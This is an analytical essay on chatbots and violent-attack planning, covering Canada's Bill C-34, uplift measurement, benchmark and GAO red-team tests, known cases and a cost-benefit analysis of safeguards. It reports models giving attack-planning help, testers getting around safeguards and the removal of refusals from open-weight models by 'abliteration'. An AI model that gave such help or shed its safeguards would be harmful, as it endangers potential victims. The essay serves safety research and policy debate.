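Canada's bill comes closest to regulating attack planning itself. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists seven types of harmful content, including content that incites violence and "terrorism or violent extremism content". The other five concern sexual exploitation, intimate images, self-harm by children, bullying of children, and hatred.

The text before the House of Commons of Canada defines an act of terrorism or violent extremism as violence or property damage that could seriously injure someone, endanger life or create a serious risk to public health or safety. The person must also have a political, religious or ideological purpose, and must intend to intimidate the public, to compel a person, government or organisation to do something, or to undermine fundamental institutions or stability. The related category of content includes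 anything that, in context, instructs or counsels someone to commit such an act, or provides skills or expertise that enable someone to commit one. It also includes threats, recruitment, fundraising and some kinds of promotion, but excludes content with a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, education or art.

A chatbot's answer could therefore be terrorism content if it helped an extremist prepare an attack. The definition of content that incites violence doesn't require a particular motive, but it covers only content that actively encourages or threatens violence, and a chatbot can explain how to carry out an attack without encouraging it. So the bill treats instructions for a massacre as harmful content if the killer's motive is ideological, but may not if the motive is a personal grievance. British law had a similar gap when police dealt with lone planners who had no ideological cause.

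**Which chatbots the bill covers.** The bill regulates chatbots that the public in Canada can reach through a website or application and that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. It would apply to those with more users than a number the government has yet to set, and to smaller ones that the government designates as a significant risk. A general-purpose assistant could qualify, since the test is what users can do with it. Besides reducing the risk of harmful content, the operator would have two main duties:

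- If a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could cause death or serious bodily harm, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where he can reach a human being. The same applies to suicidal thoughts and self-harm.
- It must take adequate measures to reduce the risk of harmful behaviour by the chatbot, including encouraging people to commit acts that could kill or seriously injure someone.

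The duty to interrupt doesn't depend on ideology, weapon or number of victims, so it covers cases that the definition of terrorism misses. Under the bill, operators need not proactively search for harmful content, but a chatbot cannot interrupt a user who announces an intention to kill unless software recognises the announcement. In practice, operators would need automatic detection in live conversations, though not necessarily employees who read them.

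The duty to reduce the risk of harmful content is vaguer for chatbots than for social media. For social media companies, the bill lists factors for judging whether measures are adequate, including the size of the service and the company's resources. It also excuses those companies from measures that would unreasonably limit users' expression. The chatbot section contains neither provision. The new Digital Safety Commission would still have to consider freedom of expression when writing regulations and guidelines, but until it issued them, a cautious chatbot operator might refuse to answer legitimate questions about terrorism.

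**Disclosure of reporting thresholds.** Each operator would have to submit a digital safety plan that includes the criteria and processes, "if any", it uses to decide when to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. The plan would also have to state how many notifications the operator made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The public version would have to omit the circumstances and anything else about the notifications that could prejudice an investigation, and the operator could withhold trade secrets and some confidential business information. Because of the words "if any", an operator with no threshold for notifying the police could comply by disclosing that it has none.

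The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when operators should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force. It would first have to consult the force and the privacy commissioner. The guidelines would start from reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury. Since these are guidelines, an operator that ignored them would not automatically break the law. A review within three years of the law taking effect would examine how well companies' notification measures worked.

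The bill's maximum penalty for breaking a duty is C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with C$20 billion in revenue could face C$600 million for one violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new violation. Defying an order of the Commission, obstructing it or misleading it is a separate offence, with a maximum fine of C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The lawyer Sookman notes that the bill gives victims no general right to sue companies for online harms and leaves most of the detail to later regulations.

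In FIPA's *Much needed online safety rules must not be used as backdoor to* (2026), a civil liberties coalition warned that the bill would broaden the definition of terrorism and lead companies to censor lawful advocacy, journalism and art. The bill's definitions apply only within the new act, and its exclusion for legitimate purposes addresses part of the complaint. But companies would be the first to apply that exclusion, and they might remove or refuse too much to avoid large penalties. The Charter Statement tabled by the justice minister in Canada's House of Commons in October listed freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect.

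The bill moved quickly in the autumn. It had not yet reached second-reading debate on October 23, when Griffin (2026), in *'Waiting too long'*, reported that young people wanted stronger rules. By November 19, a paediatrician was urging the government to pass it quickly (The Canadian Press, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital*, 2026). The digital rights group OpenMedia asked the heritage committee for a more independent Commission and for safety plans that protect users' rights (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*).

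On December 5 the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, by the media policy blogger howardalaw (2026). The minister responsible, Marc Miller, had already testified and cited the Tumbler Ridge shooting in support of the bill. He said he was open to amendments, which the government has the majority to accept or reject. The main disputes in howardalaw's account are over the ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hatred, so the provisions on violent users may pass with little change.

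### A shooting that kills twelve people

Suppose a man with a personal grievance spends three weeks asking a popular chatbot to help him plan a shooting. The model's developer also runs the chatbot. The model helps him choose a place and a time, and he kills twelve people with an ordinary firearm. The table shows what each rule would have required the developer to do about this danger before the attack.

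| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Required beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' usage policies | In use | Nothing by law; the user broke the company's own rules |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk frameworks | In use | Nothing specific to shootings |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published framework, but for other dangers |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | The same as California |
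| EU code of practice | In use by its signatories | Nothing, unless the developer had identified this as a systemic risk |
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | Bill | Nothing; the duty falls on officials |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Not law | Probably nothing specific to shootings |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | In committee | Interrupt the user if he stated his intention; reduce the risk that the chatbot encourages killing; disclose any criteria for notifying the police |

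No law in force specifically required the developer to test whether its model would help with such a shooting, or to stop it from helping. The developer might have done both voluntarily, and a court might later find that it had been negligent. A higher death toll would not have changed the developer's duties under SB 53, because the gunman used a firearm and carried out the attack himself. But if the model had been capable of giving him expert help with a chemical weapon that could injure hundreds, SB 53 would have required the developer to address that risk in its framework, even if the attack killed only twelve.

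Under Bill C-34, the operator's duties would depend largely on what the man typed. If he wrote that he wanted to kill people, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and refer him to a crisis service, but the operator would not have to close his account or call the police. If he revealed a political cause, the planning advice itself could be terrorism content, which the operator would have to take adequate measures to prevent. If he mentioned neither and presented his questions as research for a novel, the operator might have no clear duty to interrupt him.

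## How much AI adds to an attacker's ability

The argument for a stricter duty depends partly on whether chatbots make attacks easier to plan or carry out. Researchers try to measure this as uplift, meaning how much a model adds to a person's ability beyond what they could get from ordinary public sources in similar time. A transcript of a model answering a dangerous question isn't enough to show uplift, because the user might have found the same answer with a search engine.

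Uplift is a difference between two probabilities, for the same person attempting the same task in the same period:

*uplift = P(success with the model and public sources) − P(success with public sources alone)*

If someone has a 10% chance of producing a workable plan in a week with a search engine, and a 25% chance with a chatbot as well, the chatbot's uplift is 15 percentage points. Researchers can make the same comparison for the time a task takes or the quality of the result. Uplift can be negative, since a confident wrong answer may waste an attacker's time. It also varies between people. A trained army engineer will usually learn less from an explanation of explosives than a teenager will.

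### Why knowledge and willingness need separate tests

People often treat a model's knowledge, or its willingness to answer, as if it were uplift. Each needs its own measurement.

| | Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can the model produce accurate and useful help? | Test a version that doesn't refuse, and have experts check the answers |
| Willingness | Does the model give that help to a member of the public? | Send requests to the version people actually use, and count what it answers |
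| Uplift | Is the person better off than with ordinary sources? | Compare people, or at least answers, with and without the model |

A model that is very capable in chemistry adds nothing to an attacker's ability if it refuses to help him. A model that does answer may also add nothing, because its answers are wrong or only repeat what an encyclopedia already explains. Each generation of models tends to be better at chemistry, since the skill that could help a bomb-maker also makes a model useful to chemists. Whether a model answers dangerous questions depends on its safeguards, which a developer can strengthen and a user can sometimes remove.

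Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. If "ordinary public sources" include rival chatbots, the uplift from any one model may be close to zero, because the attacker could have asked another. Every developer could then truthfully say that its own model made little difference, even if chatbots as a group made a large one. Comparing a model with web search avoids this problem, although search engines now also give AI-written answers.

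### The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has published the most direct attempt to measure how much AI helps people plan attacks. Its pilot, announced in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), put almost 2,500 questions to 27 models, though DW reported a count of more than 2,300.

The questions covered 26 of the 151 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation has catalogued. The testers asked each question once, in English, and graded the answer without following up or trying to get around a refusal. They varied the user's stated purpose, and models complied more often when the user claimed to be doing research. To judge uplift, the testers had software run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could have found in a comparable time. They then compared the model's answer with that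 material.

The models refused fully in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. According to DW's report, 32% of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

These figures show why willingness and uplift need separate measures. Full refusals made up 57% of responses, so the other 43% gave the user something. If no full refusal contained usable help, then about 11% of all responses complied with a harmful request but offered little beyond what a web search would provide. Counting all 43% as usable help would therefore overstate it by about a third.

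Refusals also varied by topic. Models refused about 80% of questions on explosives, but only about a third of those on edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that developers should train models to refuse more than the most recognisable threats. The low refusal rate for improvised chemical weapons is hard to excuse. Many questions about knives are ordinary, though, and an attacker needs little instruction to use one, so the rate for edged weapons is harder to interpret.

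On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond publicly available information. Testers judged answers from nine of them to be technically accurate and detailed enough to act on. So the usable third included more than generic planning advice. But the testers graded only text, and someone with accurate instructions still needs materials, skill and a safe place to work.

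The pilot's 32% average may not reflect typical use, because it isn't weighted by how many people use each model. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight and only four were closed, whereas much of the public uses a few closed chatbots. Two of the open-weight models had been modified to remove their refusals, a process called abliteration, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, those two could account for at most seven of the 32 percentage points, and the other 25 models would still have given usable help at least a quarter of the time.

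Anthropic's Claude ranked safest along with Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese model MiniMax was close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest, along with the two stripped versions. An open-weight model can therefore be as likely to refuse harmful requests as a closed one, but altering it can remove that protection.

Tech Against Terrorism describes its results as a conservative floor, because a real user can rephrase a question or keep asking. This is a fair point about models' willingness to answer, but it is less clearly right about uplift, since the software that ran the web searches may have found less than a patient person would. The organisation also designed and graded the test itself and offers to work with developers on their testing, so it would help if someone independent repeated the test.

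A larger round of testing followed in October 2026. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and some requests began with a plain statement that the user was a terrorist. Three in five models failed, meaning that they scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject".

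Under this strict standard, a model could refuse hundreds of requests and fail for answering one. The strictness is reasonable because an attacker may need only one good answer, but the failure rate doesn't measure how often a user would get help. It also can't be compared with the July figure to show that models got worse, because the organisation reported a share of responses in July and a share of models in October.

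The most informative October result compares a single model before and after abliteration, which removed its refusals but gave it no new expertise. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before the change and about 3 afterwards, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). The drop shows that someone can remove a model's refusals almost completely. How much the altered model would help a terrorist depends on the expertise it already had, and Llama 3.1 8B is small and, by the standards of late 2026, old.

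Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. But apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested. People who run a model on their own computers leave few traces, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

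### The US government's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, ran a test closer to a real attempt. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and kept going until they had a complete plan. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they randomly assigned two platforms to an attack with a homemade explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

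All four platforms produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. The plans named specific targets and methods. The plans for explosive attacks also gave an exact date and time, while those for attacks on the grid were less precise about timing. Every platform's safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got around them with techniques that GAO describes as common.

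GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that the experts included the commander of a big-city bomb squad. Experts also advised the investigators on which parts they could safely check. GAO's finding is therefore that experts think the plans would probably work, but the investigators did not carry any of them out.

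GAO wrote on its summary page that the information "wasn't new", and that the AI platforms had put it together within hours rather than weeks or months. If that is right, the models saved an attacker a lot of time without telling him anything secret. But GAO's description of its method doesn't mention a second team trying to produce the same plans with a search engine, so "weeks or months" seems to be a judgement rather than a measurement. GAO also cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and professional investigators may be quicker than most people.

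The tests also can't be used to rank the companies, because GAO ran the exercise only once on each platform and did not disclose which platform produced which result. One success shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often the same approach would work. All four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation and will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, plans early hearings on AI risks. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) quotes her as saying that without action by Congress "it is a question of when — not if" someone uses AI to carry out a major attack. GAO showed that a determined user could get a plan. Hassan's forecast also depends on how many people want such a plan and would act on it, which GAO did not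 study.

### The test with teenage accounts

In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online harm, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers opened accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and ran 18 scenarios. The prompts contained clues to the user's outlook, such as racist or antisemitic ideas and the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them.

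ASIS International reported that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97% of responses. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped. Claude was also the only one that consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, which it did in 76% of responses.

The test mainly measured whether a chatbot would notice a pattern in a user's questions and stop helping. One chatbot, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence*, declined to suggest where to buy knives, explaining that the user had already asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the layout of a particular school. Any of these questions could be innocent when asked alone.

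The CCDH test is good evidence about whether chatbots will help a would-be attacker, but rather weak evidence about how much that help adds to his ability, because a teenager can find a map of his school or a shop that sells knives without a chatbot. A chatbot that stops and points him to a crisis service might still do some good, because it interrupts him when he may be undecided.

OpenAI and Google both responded that newer models were already in place. That is a reasonable objection to using the results to describe ChatGPT today, but it doesn't show that the newer model would have done better on the same questions. GAO tested ChatGPT several months later and still obtained a workable plan, although its investigators had to get around the safeguards first. The two tests used different methods, so comparing them can't show whether ChatGPT improved.

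### What the real cases show

Only real cases show how attackers have used AI, since tests describe what a model might do for them. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker of publicly known incidents lists more than 30 cases of people using AI for practical help with terrorism, extremist violence or other mass attacks. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. ICCT, which counts only terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America, has identified at least 11 involving AI since the start of 2025.

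The tracker's death toll covers everyone who died in attacks where someone used AI for help, whether or not the help mattered. To say that AI caused a death, an investigator would have to show that without the chatbot the attack would not have happened or would have killed fewer people. The count could also be too low, because police don't always find or publish a suspect's chatbot conversations, and prosecutions tend to come to light long after the planning.

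In January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured several people. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activity. The man was a serving special forces soldier, so he had more relevant training than almost any other user. The chatbot may have saved him some searching, but he could probably have carried out the attack without it.

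In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. All of them survived. The boy had reportedly used ChatGPT during months of preparation. A knife attack needs almost no technical knowledge, so if the chatbot contributed, it was probably by helping him organise his thoughts or strengthening his resolve. That kind of help is the hardest to detect afterwards. He might also have spent months planning the attack without a chatbot.

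*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. This case comes closer to the fear behind many of the tests, that AI will give attackers knowledge they lack, because most people don't know how to make explosives. But the timing doesn't prove that the group used the chatbot's answers to build the bomb. An organised group may have had manuals, experienced members and other sources.

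Authorities have also said that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and allege that he may have used AI to do so. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. Such failures rarely become public, so a list of known attacks probably overstates how often AI help works.

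### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Interviews with former members of Boko Haram give the most detailed account of how an organised group uses AI. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, spoke to 27 people who had left either Boko Haram or a rival faction, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). She interviewed them 57 times, according to Ingram's *The handler was the app*, and published the study in July 2026.

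The former members described regular use of ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. In a passage quoted by ADF Magazine, Juelich wrote that the groups had built AI into their work "through specialized units and internal training". They used it to plan attacks and solve problems with their weapons. According to ICCT's summary of the study, AI also helped them make their explosive devices more powerful, and jihadist groups give their regional affiliates guidance on using it.

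ISWAP's attack on a base surrounded by trenches shows both how a chatbot helped the fighters and how much else they needed. A commander asked the chatbot how to copy a motorcycle jump from a film, and it gave him steps to follow. Mechanics then modified the motorcycles, and the riders practised over trenches they had dug themselves. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reported that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. They went on to take the base. The chatbot supplied or refined an idea that the group might not have managed to use otherwise.

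This is better evidence of uplift than a graded transcript, because the users were real militants who could compare working with AI to working without it. But the interviewees were recalling events after they had left, and they may have exaggerated or misremembered. They also had weapons, money and years of fighting experience, so the findings may not apply to a teenager acting alone.

Juelich judged that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional". Some former members said the group had earlier considered mass-casualty weapons, and she treated their enthusiasm for AI as a warning about future chemical and biological attacks. The interviews show militants improving methods they already used, not acquiring a kind of weapon that had been out of reach.

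### The case that AI changes little

Some terrorism researchers accept nearly all of this evidence but still think people overstate the danger. They think generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do.

Broekaert and Clarke begin their argument with the work of Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism and technology, who argues that violent extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, portable and available in shops. Governments in the 2000s warned about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and later about terrorist cyberattacks, while attackers used knives and vehicles. An attacker who can drive a car into a crowd doesn't need a chatbot to design a more elaborate attack. Broekaert and Clarke add that the wider debate about what drives terrorists to innovate is unsettled.

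The information was also available before chatbots. Terrorists have researched their targets from laptops for many years, using maps, official websites and commercial images. A chatbot can sort through this material faster, but an attacker who would have done the research anyway learns much the same things. GAO's finding that the information wasn't new is consistent with this, as is much of what is known about the Las Vegas attack.

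For more ambitious weapons, the sceptics think a lack of information seldom stops an attacker. Making and using a chemical or biological weapon takes practical skill, materials and repeated trials. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious operational capability. Instructions from a chatbot would have removed only some of its difficulties. Chatbots also sometimes make things up, and a novice may be unable to tell which step is wrong.

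Using a chatbot can also expose an attacker, because commercial services keep records that may alert the company or become evidence in court. The soldier in Las Vegas and the boy in Pirkkala both left traces of what they had asked.

Sceptics also worry that security agencies will divert money and attention from the most common kinds of attack to imagined AI plots. They want researchers to give more weight to demonstrated use than to scenarios. ICCT's October analysis does part of this by comparing twelve actual plots with experts' predictions, although ICCT is less sceptical and describes AI as quickly becoming a key feature of terrorist activity. Eleven of the plots were in Europe and North America, which is a small number for a period of nearly two years in regions where so many people now use chatbots.

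### The reply to "it was available anyway"

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, agrees with much of the sceptics' account of how terrorists choose tools but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that, by the sceptics' criteria, an open-weight model without its safeguards is close to an ideal tool for a terrorist, because it is cheap, easy to use and adaptable, and nobody can watch what its owner asks.

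One part of Hadley's answer about available information is speed. A fact online is of little use to a person who doesn't know what to search for, can't judge which source to trust or gives up after a few evenings. A model can find the relevant facts and fit them to his circumstances, which he might never have finished doing himself. The benchmark results support Hadley here, because about a third of responses went beyond the web-search baseline, which included what a competent person could find in a comparable time.

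Hadley also points to coaching, since a chatbot, unlike a manual, can answer questions, correct misunderstandings, suggest what to do next and encourage a user who is losing confidence. He argues that for a person radicalising alone, many small pieces of help and encouragement can add up, even if the model refuses the most dangerous request. He thinks critics wrongly imagine a single disclosure that enables someone to build a device.

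The argument about speed is strong for people with little skill or patience and weaker for organised groups, which can assign someone to do the research. Speed also matters for prevention. If planning takes a day instead of two months, friends, teachers and police have less time to notice, and the planner has less time to change his mind. But planning is only part of the preparation. Someone who finishes his plan in an afternoon may still need weeks to obtain a weapon, and he may be no more willing to use it.

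The argument about coaching is plausible but has less evidence. Hadley's benchmark can't test it because the testers asked each question separately, with no follow-up. Pirkkala may be an example of a chatbot reinforcing a plan over several months, but nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. Long conversations may also hinder an attacker. In the CCDH test, Claude refused and discouraged the user because of the earlier questions.

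The sceptics and Hadley disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. The sceptics mostly cite groups that choose methods over years, for whom efficiency is a convenience. Hadley puts most weight on isolated young people, for whom a little help could decide whether they get past the first obstacle. "Efficiency" can therefore describe the effect on a group accurately but understate the effect on a lone beginner, who might have given up without a tool that saved 80% of the work.

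### What kind of help the evidence supports

The best-supported claim is that current chatbots can save an attacker time in planning an attack with conventional weapons. GAO's investigators got complete plans within hours, some answers in the benchmark went beyond a web search, and former Boko Haram members described using chatbots for such planning. The Cambridge interviews also provide evidence that chatbots can help groups that already have weapons and experience solve practical problems.

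There is less evidence that chatbots push hesitant people towards violence. Some of the cases are consistent with it, but investigators usually learn about the conversations after an attack, when it is hard to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in the attacker's life. None of the cases described here involved a new kind of attack. The benchmark's answers on chemical and other unconventional weapons are a reason to worry that one could happen, and developers' own tests concentrate on that danger.

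None of this evidence shows how many attacks chatbots have caused. Estimating that would require knowing how many would-be attackers consult a chatbot and how much it changes each one's chance of carrying out an attack. Existing tests address only part of the second question. The testers never intended to hurt anyone, so their results can't show whether a better plan makes someone who does more likely to act.

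Researchers could give volunteers a harmless planning task of similar difficulty, let a randomly chosen half use a chatbot, and have experts score the results without knowing who had used one. This would measure how much the chatbot helps with planning much more directly than grading a model's answers does. It wouldn't measure how many attacks chatbots cause, because the volunteers don't have an attacker's motives and researchers couldn't ethically run the experiment on people who do.

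Crime statistics won't settle the question soon either, because mass-casualty attacks are rare. Suppose a country normally has 50 a year and chatbots cause ten more. If attacks occur independently, chance would typically move the annual total by about seven in either direction, so a year with 60 would not stand out clearly. The totals vary even more when attackers inspire one another. Changes in police tactics, gun laws and political tensions over the same years could also affect them.

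Chatbots may also prevent some attacks. A refusal can discourage a user, and a record of their questions can lead police to them before they act. On a service the developer monitors, these effects might offset some or all of the added danger. Someone running a model without safeguards on their own computer gets the help without the refusals or the company's records.

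## The argument for a stricter duty and the objections to each premise

Chatbots can save an attacker time, but that alone doesn't show that their developers should owe more than reasonable care. The argument for heightened responsibility needs four premises:

1. Attacks cause grave and irreversible harm.
2. Developers can foresee that some people will use their models to plan attacks.
3. Developers can reduce this misuse at an acceptable cost.
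4. Ordinary legal duties don't make developers do enough.

Without the fourth premise, the argument shows only that developers should take precautions, which negligence law already requires. Each premise has a serious objection.

### Whether attacks are worse than other harms

Suicide and domestic homicide, like attacks, are grave and irreversible. Suicide kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, far more than mass attacks do, and fraud ruins many people who will never face an attacker. Chatbots have allegedly contributed to some of these harms. AI Frontiers described a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after forming an intense bond with a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge allowed the suit to proceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a statutory duty of care to protect children from chatbots, and a legislator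 who wanted to save the most lives might start with that duty.

One reason to single out attacks is that they frighten people who were nowhere near them. People stay away from public places and governments spend more on security, which may be what a terrorist wanted. These harms are real, but people's fear often reflects news coverage more than risk, and a developer's duties shouldn't depend on how much attention a crime gets.

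Another reason for a stricter duty is that one attack can kill many people. A developer that stops one planner may save ten lives, so each successful intervention is worth more than one that prevents a single death. Ten people who die together lose no more than ten who die separately. A school or congregation that loses ten members may suffer in ways that scattered families don't, but this difference is smaller than the practical one.

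The damages from an attack may also exceed what a company can pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the legal scholar Steven Shavell's point that companies disregard liability beyond their assets. A company worth $50 million loses everything whether a court awards $50 million or $5 billion, so the larger potential award gives it no extra reason to be careful. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses compulsory insurance as a remedy. The insurer charges a premium based on the risk, so the company pays for expected losses in advance. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company has little reason to insure against damages it could not pay.

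This argument is strongest for small developers and for weapons that could kill thousands. The largest developers could probably pay the damages for a shooting that killed ten people. Inability to pay is also a problem for harms other than attacks. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after several families sued over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, and that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

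A better reason for treating attacks differently is that the victims never agreed to deal with the developer. Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* separates harm to people who entered a voluntary transaction from harm to third parties. He would keep ordinary negligence for the first group. For third parties, he proposes liability that can apply even when nobody was careless and that considers how each side's conduct contributed to the injury. Garcia's son used the chatbot, although a child in distress may not have had much real choice. The people in a school that an attacker targets had no dealings with it.

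But a woman murdered by her former husband is also a third party, so Weil's distinction supports a stricter duty for planning serious violence against other people, whether the planner wants to kill one person or fifty. It gives less support to a duty limited to terrorism or mass-casualty attacks. Lawmakers can also address both attacks and suicide. Canada's Bill C-34 would require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to attack others or to die by suicide.

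### Foreseeing misuse without knowing who will misuse the model

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and in a given year one in ten million of them uses it to plan an attack. The developer should expect about ten such users, even if it can't identify any of them. Developers have had reason to expect such misuse for some time. Heath cites a 2024 West Point exercise in which the safeguards on five platforms failed at meaningful rates when tested with 2,250 requests related to terrorism and violent extremism.

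The objection is that a developer can infer very little about any one person from a prediction about 100 million people. For example, a user who asks when a building is busiest may be a visitor, a caterer or an attacker. OpenAI made a similar argument in court after a woman sued it over the Florida State University shooting, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

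*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns against accepting that developers can accurately predict their systems' benefits but cannot predict their harms. That is a fair criticism of a developer that denies any misuse was foreseeable. It doesn't help much against OpenAI's claim about one man, because predicting that someone will misuse a product is much easier than predicting who will.

What a developer can foresee therefore limits the precautions it can owe. If it expects ten unidentified users to plan attacks, it has a reason to test the model, filter requests and train the model to refuse dangerous ones, because these precautions apply to every user. It needs evidence about a particular person before it bans him or calls the police. Once an employee has read a flagged conversation in which a user describes a target and a weapon, the company can no longer say it knew only that some users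 were likely to plan attacks.

### Learned Hand's test and the cost of a safeguard

American lawyers often introduce the question of cost with a case about the barge *Anna C*. In January 1944 it broke loose from a New York pier, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

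The judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away, the gravity of the injury if it did, and the burden of adequate precautions. Someone who fails to take a precaution is negligent if

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the loss. Hand decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so Weil explains that *P* should mean the reduction in probability that the precaution achieves. A safeguard that prevents one attack in ten gets credit only for that one.

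Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $30 million a year, and the attacks it might prevent would each kill ten people. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a figure of $14.2 million per life. Economists derive such figures from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, so they don't predict what a jury would award. Houser and Sunstein (2024), in *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*, noted that the Department of Homeland Security, which has counter-terrorism duties, relies on the Transportation Department's guidance in its analyses.

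*L = 10 × $14.2 million = $142 million*

*Break-even rate = $30 million ÷ $142 million ≈ 0.21 attacks prevented a year*

The safeguard pays for itself if it prevents one such attack every 4.7 years. This estimate leaves out injuries, public fear and the cost of the emergency response. If including them doubled the loss per attack, preventing one attack about every nine and a half years would be enough.

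It also leaves out the people whose harmless requests the safeguard refuses, such as novelists, nurses and security guards. If the safeguard wrongly refused 20 million requests a year, the result would depend on how much time and work users lost with each refusal.

| Cost of each wrongful refusal | Total burden a year | Attacks the safeguard must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $30 million | 0.21 a year, or one every 4.7 years |
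| $1 | $50 million | 0.35 a year, or one every 2.8 years |
| $5 | $130 million | 0.92 a year, or one every 13 months |

At $5 each, the wrongful refusals cost more than three times as much as the safeguard. Halving their number would reduce the break-even rate from 0.92 attacks a year to 0.56. A developer may therefore justify a safeguard more easily by making it more accurate than by making it cheaper. Nobody yet knows how many attacks a real safeguard prevents, so the example can show what a supporter of stricter rules would have to establish, but not whether the rules would meet that standard.

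Some people will object to weighing minor annoyances against deaths at all. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* proposes comparing individuals in pairs instead of adding up everyone's burdens and losses, starting with the person who bears the highest burden and the person who faces the highest expected loss. This may favour the victims less than it seems to. No single refusal is as bad as being killed, but the expected loss from a death is smaller when the death is unlikely.

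If the safeguard prevents 0.21 attacks a year in a country of 340 million people, and everyone faces the same risk, the safeguard is worth about nine cents a year to each person. A user who loses an hour's work to a wrongful refusal loses more than that. The comparison changes if some people, such as pupils at a school a user has named, face a much higher risk than everyone else. So the pairwise approach supports strong action when identifiable people are threatened, but gives less support to refusing broad categories of questions.

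### Whether attackers would go elsewhere

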